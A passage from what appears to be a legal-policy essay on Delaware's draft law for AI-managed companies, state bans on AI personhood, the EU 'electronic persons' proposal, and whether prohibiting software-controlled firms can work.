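The project began with a joint resolution of the General Assembly. The state's AI Commission then set up a subcommittee to design a way of testing AI agents in corporate governance (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). Delaware News reported that the Commission was to have comprehensive legislation ready by January 2026, but the draft came about five months later.

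On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. TechSpot reports that Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, is set to replace Comer as chair (Sprunt 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*).

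According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill as of November 19, 2026. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee, expects the General Assembly to consider it in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### Bans on AI personhood

Several states, by contrast, have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, land or the weather.

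None of these clearly covers an ordinary company that an AI system runs. The North Dakota definition that excludes AI also includes organisations, and an LLC is an organisation no matter who or what makes its decisions. A judge in Idaho or Utah who enforced the test company's lamp contract would be recognising the LLC. The software would gain no rights from the ruling and still could not sue in its own name.

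A Delaware AIC would make the question slightly harder, since the draft treats its AI agent as a person for one purpose. A Utah court could still enforce the company's contract without deciding the manager's legal status. If Utah's legislators want to keep AI-run companies out of court, they need to say so in a statute.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would prevent AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. That would rule out an AIC formed in Ohio. But a founder could give the title of manager to a friend who approves whatever the software decides, and Ohio's rules on management would not normally govern a company registered in Delaware. Hoel and Aguirre are right to require a human with real control, if courts can check for it.

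The Idaho law rests on the concession theory, because it treats personhood as something the state may decline to grant. Utah's legislators also accounted for the real entity theory by forbidding officials to "recognise" an AI person, which would matter if such a person could exist without a grant from the state. Ohio's bill is closer to the aggregate theory, because it would require humans to hold the offices through which a company acts.

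### Electronic persons

The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in a non-binding resolution on robotics in February 2017, asking the European Commission only to consider the status as a long-term option.

The same list of options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, either of which could pay an injured person without making the robot a legal person. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against robot personhood in 2018. In October 2020 the Parliament concluded in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems did not need legal personality.

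The proposal resembles Dewey's approach because it called the robot a person so that the robot would pay, whether or not it had a mind or members. Delaware's drafters have kept that aim but put the duty to pay on a company with an owner and a minimum amount of cash, which is a considerable improvement.

### Whether prohibition can work

Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that governments could hardly prevent software from controlling companies even if they wanted to. The argument has four steps:

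1. Software can already lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, usually through an arrangement like Bayern's.
2. A company can move its registration to another jurisdiction quickly, without moving its business, and other states generally accept the new jurisdiction's rules on who may run it.
3. Governments, especially in the United States, do not know who controls the companies they register.
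4. Registration brings in fees, while much of the harm a company does falls elsewhere. Some jurisdiction will therefore accept the companies that others refuse.

LoPucki thought the result dangerous because he expected such companies to do best at first in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez start from a similar premise, that prohibition will fail, but conclude that Delaware should let the companies incorporate there.

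Much of what has happened since 2018 supports LoPucki's account of the incentives. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit" to the state's income, according to Spotlight Delaware. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the trial.

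Other jurisdictions have passed or proposed similar laws. Wyoming has let LLCs declare themselves "algorithmically managed" since 2021. Utah refuses to recognise AI as a person but does recognise organisations that run on blockchain software. Argentina has a 2026 proposal for non-human companies. The US federal government has given up collecting the names of American companies' owners, so LoPucki's third step remains as strong as it was.

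The terms of the Delaware draft fit the theory less well. An AIC faces stricter rules than an ordinary LLC on naming its owner, holding cash, keeping records and replacing a lost member. If states competed only by relaxing their rules, Delaware would have offered a company with no members and no capital. Legislators evidently worry about the state's reputation as well as the fees it collects.

However, an owner who dislikes those rules can register an ordinary LLC with the same office, name a friend as manager and let software run it. The owner would lose the special protection against agency claims but avoid the audits and the capital requirement. The strict form will therefore attract mainly careful owners, and a trial of it will make AI-run companies look safer than they are. A legislature that believes in the AIC rules would have to apply them to every LLC in which software makes the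 main decisions. Identifying those LLCs would require examining passwords, logs and amendment clauses, as a judge has to do in the test company's case.

LoPucki's conclusion is also too strong for governments other than the one that registers the company. Congress could require a human owner for every American company, and no state could then compete by dropping the requirement. Congress passed a national rule of this kind in the Corporate Transparency Act, and a change in federal policy, rather than competition between states, ended that rule for American companies. A shop could still register abroad, but to sell to Americans it would need suppliers, deliveries and a way to take payment in the United States, and the government can regulate all of those.

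States can also act without waiting for Congress. Ohio cannot choose the manager of a Delaware company, but it can require any company that sells lamps to its residents to carry insurance and name someone to accept legal papers, as long as the rule does not single out companies from other states. Ohio can apply such a rule without finding out whether software runs the company, so an owner gains nothing by hiding that.
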